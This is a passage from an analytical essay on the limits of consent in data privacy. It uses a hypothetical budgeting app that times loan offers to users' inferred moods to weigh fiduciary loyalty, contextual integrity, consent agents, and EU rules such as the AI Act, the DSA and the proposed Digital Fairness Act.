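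Elvy also objects to making the standard of consent depend on risk. She finds it unclear which uses would count as high-risk, and thinks consent should be meaningful whenever a company relies on it. The first point is fair, especially if companies would classify their own practices. But if every trivial use of data had to pass all four tests, people would face even more consent requests than they do now. It would be better to let companies make some trivial uses without asking.

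The two scholars disagree less about what consent can achieve. Elvy accepts that consent alone can't protect people and that the law should sometimes stop them from waiving their rights. California's privacy law already invalidates contract terms that waive the rights it gives consumers.

### Notices for people who aren't deciding

A notice can be useful even if it doesn't help anyone consent. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019), Daniel Susser argued that the usual criticisms of notice and consent are good objections to the consent but give little reason to object to the notice. Notices can still help the public hold companies to account. For example, Forbes could expose Facebook's late addition of "research" to its Data Use Policy because the policy was public.

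Regulators can also hold companies to their privacy notices. Since the late 1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission has treated a company's broken privacy promises as deceptive trade practices. Solove thinks the notices would have meant little without this enforcement.

A notice for journalists and regulators should be different from one for users. The budgeting company could show users its thirty words and publish a long document listing every inference it makes, the data behind it and the businesses that receive it. The long document would be very useful to an investigator, even though it would be useless as a request for consent. But publicity can't help much if the practice is legal and the company doesn't mind the criticism.

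### Loyalty

A duty of loyalty arises from the relationship between a company and the people who trust it. In a 2016 article, the law professor Jack Balkin called some technology companies "information fiduciaries" because, like doctors and lawyers, they learn sensitive things about people who depend on them. Their duties would be narrower than a doctor's. They could still make money from people's data, but they could not use it to betray those people's trust. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed that companies should not design products or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

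The budgeting company could still charge for its app or show ordinary advertisements. If users provided records to get help with their spending, the company could not use those records to find when they were most likely to borrow. Explaining this on screen would not make it loyal, because the company would still be using their trust against them. The savings prompts in the requested version would be loyal if the company chose them to help users save.

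Consent helps create the relationship and define its purpose. It may also permit a particular conflict of interest, as when a client lets a lawyer act for her despite one, which is sometimes allowed. But the client has to understand the conflict, and she can't release the lawyer from loyalty altogether by ticking a box.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business which profits from its users' weaknesses can't be loyal to both. The objection seems more serious for the budgeting app than for a navigation app, whose users and owners both want it to work. The law could require the budgeting app's company to put users first, as it requires doctors in profit-making hospitals to put patients first. But the duty would then forbid the company's business model, not just improve its behaviour, and lawmakers should be open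 about that.

It can also be hard to say what loyalty requires. If a user's boiler breaks, a loan offered at midnight might be what she needs. To serve her best interests, the company has to judge what they are, and it may be wrong.

### The norms of the setting

According to Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", information should flow in a way that fits the setting in which someone shared it. Whether it does depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Consent is one possible set of terms, and the appropriate terms depend on the setting. For example, a patient tells her doctor things in confidence, while a taxpayer reports her income because the law requires it.

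If a practice departs from the norms of its setting, Nissenbaum treats this as a warning but not a final verdict, since the new practice might be better. She then asks how it affects people's interests and wider values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

A user sends her transactions to the budgeting app so that it can sort them. When the company turns them into a record of her moods and uses that record to sell loans, both the type of information and the terms change. This use also undermines the purpose of budgeting, so the practice probably fails the test even if she clicked "accept". If she asks the app to track her moods to help her budget, it makes the same sensitive inference, but the inference serves that purpose and her request helps to set suitable terms. Consent therefore affects the result without settling it. The test also covers people who never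 agreed to anything, such as the woman whose mood a shop inferred from her purchases.

Susser and colleagues similarly observe that Americans tolerate a good deal of interference with their choices as shoppers but less as voters. A user might reasonably accept sales tactics from a lender that she wouldn't accept from a budgeting app.

However, new services may have no settled norms, and companies can help create the norms people judge them by. If every budgeting app timed loan offers to users' moods, people might come to expect it. Nissenbaum's further questions guard against this, but answering them requires deciding what a budgeting app is for, and a company that has always sold loans through its app may disagree with its users about that.

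### A right against manipulation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cass Sunstein's 2025 book on manipulation proposes a right not to be manipulated. He applies this right to artificial intelligence, deepfakes and "sludge", which means making something harder than necessary to discourage people from doing it. Cookie notices that hide the refusal button are an example of sludge.

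In the earlier article *Manipulation as Theft*, Sunstein worried that a general legal right against manipulation would be vague and cover too much. He thought lawmakers should probably begin by forbidding particular practices. This seems sensible, given how much philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. A law against timing credit offers to coincide with inferred distress would be easier to follow than a law against manipulative credit offers, and it wouldn't require a judge to choose among six accounts of manipulation.

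Sunstein compared some manipulators to thieves because they take people's money without real permission. This comparison makes consent very important, since taking something with the owner's permission isn't theft. A right against manipulation would protect users of the concealed and policy versions, who never agreed to be manipulated. But a user who knowingly accepted the loan offers could probably waive the right, unless the law prohibited waivers. The right would therefore mainly prevent companies from going ahead without a clear agreement, which makes it less of an alternative to consent than it first appears.

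### Deciding together

None of these proposals lets people decide jointly what a company may learn from their data. Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the "horizontal" relations between people who resemble each other. Individual consent addresses only the vertical relation, but the budgeting company's power to recognise low moods in strangers comes from the horizontal relations. Viljoen argues that people should govern horizontal relations through democratic institutions, because the effects fall on whole groups.

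The app's users might elect a board, with some seats reserved for people who had refused the app. The board could allow the company to train a model for savings prompts but forbid it to sell the model to shops. Each person would still decide whether to use the app, but one person's consent would not authorise uses that affected everyone else. The board could also approve valuable uses that individuals might not bother to permit, such as research on debt and depression.

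If most users were indifferent to privacy, however, they could outvote the few who cared a great deal, leaving them little better off than in the market that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled. The board would probably need limits on what it could approve, and these would again be duties that don't depend on anyone's agreement.

### Letting software answer

A person could tell her browser or another program what she is willing to accept and let it answer consent notices for her, instead of reading each one. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes earlier attempts to do this. More than fifteen years ago, some browsers introduced a "Do Not Track" signal, but the advertising industry ignored it. Germany later created a legal framework for consent management services, then let websites disregard their signals. By June 2026, the German data protection commissioner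 had certified only one such service.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making these signals binding as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. Websites would have had to respect choices people made through browsers, operating systems or "consent agents", with an exception for journalistic media. The member states' governments removed this duty in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they kept two smaller improvements. People would be able to refuse cookies with one click, and a website would then have to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose, instead of the six months the Commission had proposed.

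None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts a position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Cornelißen reports that Parliament expects to do so in February 2027.

Solove doubts that software could make these decisions well, because whether to share data depends on the risks and benefits in each case, though he accepts that refusing everything is easy to automate. A user whose software refuses on her behalf may miss a useful service but keeps all her claims, whereas consent gives some of them up, perhaps to a practice she never imagined. It would make sense to let the software refuse freely but require it to check with her before accepting anything unusual.

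Language models make this more practical than it was when Solove wrote. A program could find the sentence about moods in the budgeting app's policy and ask the user whether she wanted loan offers when she felt low. She would still make the choice herself, knowing what she was agreeing to, but she would need to trust the program. If its maker also sold advertising, the maker would have a reason to interpret her wishes as allowing more than she intended, so it would need a duty of loyalty too.

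The governments' text would also let websites use cookies without consent for six purposes, including anonymous audience counts and measuring advertisements matched only to the page. Cornelißen explains that companies could also use personal data to develop and run AI systems without consent, on the basis of "legitimate interest". They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could object. Removing consent for harmless audience counts spares people a pointless request, but if AI training needs no consent, people depend much more on the other safeguards because they cannot refuse beforehand.

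### Practices that consent does not legalise

Some laws forbid a practice without asking whether people agreed to it. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system when several conditions hold together:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- it aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
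- it leads them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban is meant to protect people's ability to make their own decisions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

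Consent isn't listed as an exception, but it can affect whether the ban applies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion". As Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises them, a system is likely engaged in lawful persuasion if it operates transparently, facilitates free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant laws. This test resembles the awareness route and has the same weakness, since a company can tell customers that it times loans to their low moods and still be exploiting those customers.

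According to the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, the bans should not affect medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, "for example explicit consent". Consent here is required in addition to a profession's other duties. A therapist who uses an AI system to change how a patient responds to fear needs the patient's agreement and must also treat the patient competently. Adding a consent form would not make the budgeting company's loan offers therapy.

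Under the same recital, common and legitimate advertising that complies with the law should not in itself count as harmful manipulation. The company would certainly rely on this. It could add that a few hundred pounds of debt isn't significant harm, which may be true for a user with savings but not for one behind on her rent. Article 5(1)(b) might help the second user, because it bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. But it also requires significant harm, and it doesn't cover vulnerability that comes only from an ordinary bad evening.

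Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates people, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require significant harm. But it applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it probably doesn't cover the budgeting app. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers.

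On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would fill much of this gap. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit all traders, not just platforms, from using deceptive or manipulative interfaces. An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcomed this power but thought it should also cover offline practices. They also welcomed the proposal's recognition that anyone can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, not just because of age or disability.

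Article 12 would ban advertisements targeted through profiling that uses special categories of data, which include health data. A company could no longer defend such advertisements by saying that users had agreed. The ban would cover the budgeting app only if a low mood counts as health data. In 2022 the EU's top court held that information that only indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation can fall within the special categories, so an inference of depression might well count too. A company could try to avoid the ban by inferring only that a user was "likely to borrow".

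The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment would have closed this loophole by banning personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 doesn't include this wider ban. The omission could also weaken the AI Act, since an advertisement that complies with consumer law is harder to call manipulative. The Digital Fairness Act is only a proposal, and Parliament and the governments could still change it.

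### Overruling an adult's agreement

Suppose the company shows its thirty-word notice on a Sunday afternoon, and a competent adult understands it and says yes. She rarely borrows on impulse, can't spare £4 a month for the paid version, and doesn't much mind an occasional loan offer in exchange for a free app. A law that forbids the offers disregards her decision and may leave her without an app she can afford. Solove takes this worry seriously, because if the law set aside every choice that people made with poor information or under some influence, they would have very few choices left.

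Defenders of such laws can reply that the duty falls on the company. The user may still borrow whenever she likes, but the company may not seek out the moments when she is most vulnerable. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin made a related argument in 2000 about courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. She argued that a court may be refusing to help one person exploit another, rather than protecting the weaker party from her own decision.

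This explains why a law can have a motive other than paternalism, but the user still loses her option, because forbidding a sale also prevents the purchase. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin called a ban on making cigarettes "impure" paternalism because it restricts manufacturers for the sake of smokers. If the only reason for the company's duty is that the loans are bad for people who want the offers, the law is paternalistic even if it fines only the company. The reply is stronger when there are other reasons, such as harm to people who never agreed.

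Another reply is that many people never made the choice that the law supposedly overrules. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The typical user of the policy version is in a similar position. She wanted to see where her money went, and a ban on mood-timed loans would not override any decision she had made.

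But Mill's argument also implies that a warning is usually enough if there is time to give one. The company has plenty of time, so doubts about consent in the policy version support a better request for consent more clearly than a ban. A ban would also apply to people whose consent isn't doubtful. In Farronato and colleagues' experiment, most acceptances on notices with a hidden refusal button would probably have happened anyway. A law that treated all of them as invalid would disregard many real preferences, even if some were weak.

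Doubtful consent is therefore not enough to justify a ban. Solove observes that people are allowed to buy unhealthy food but not tainted food, and to become firefighters but not to agree to be put at risk by flammable products. Hardly anyone wants the taint or the flammability for its own sake, so these bans take away little that people want. A ban on all loan offers in budgeting apps would take away more, because some users want to hear about loans. A ban on timing the offers to low moods would be easier to defend, because the company could still send them at fixed hours, and a user who suddenly needed a loan to fix a broken boiler could still ask for one in the app.

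The free app might still disappear if it depended on the extra loans that people take when they feel low. That would be a real loss for a user who understood the offers and could resist them, but users who couldn't resist them would have been paying for her free app.
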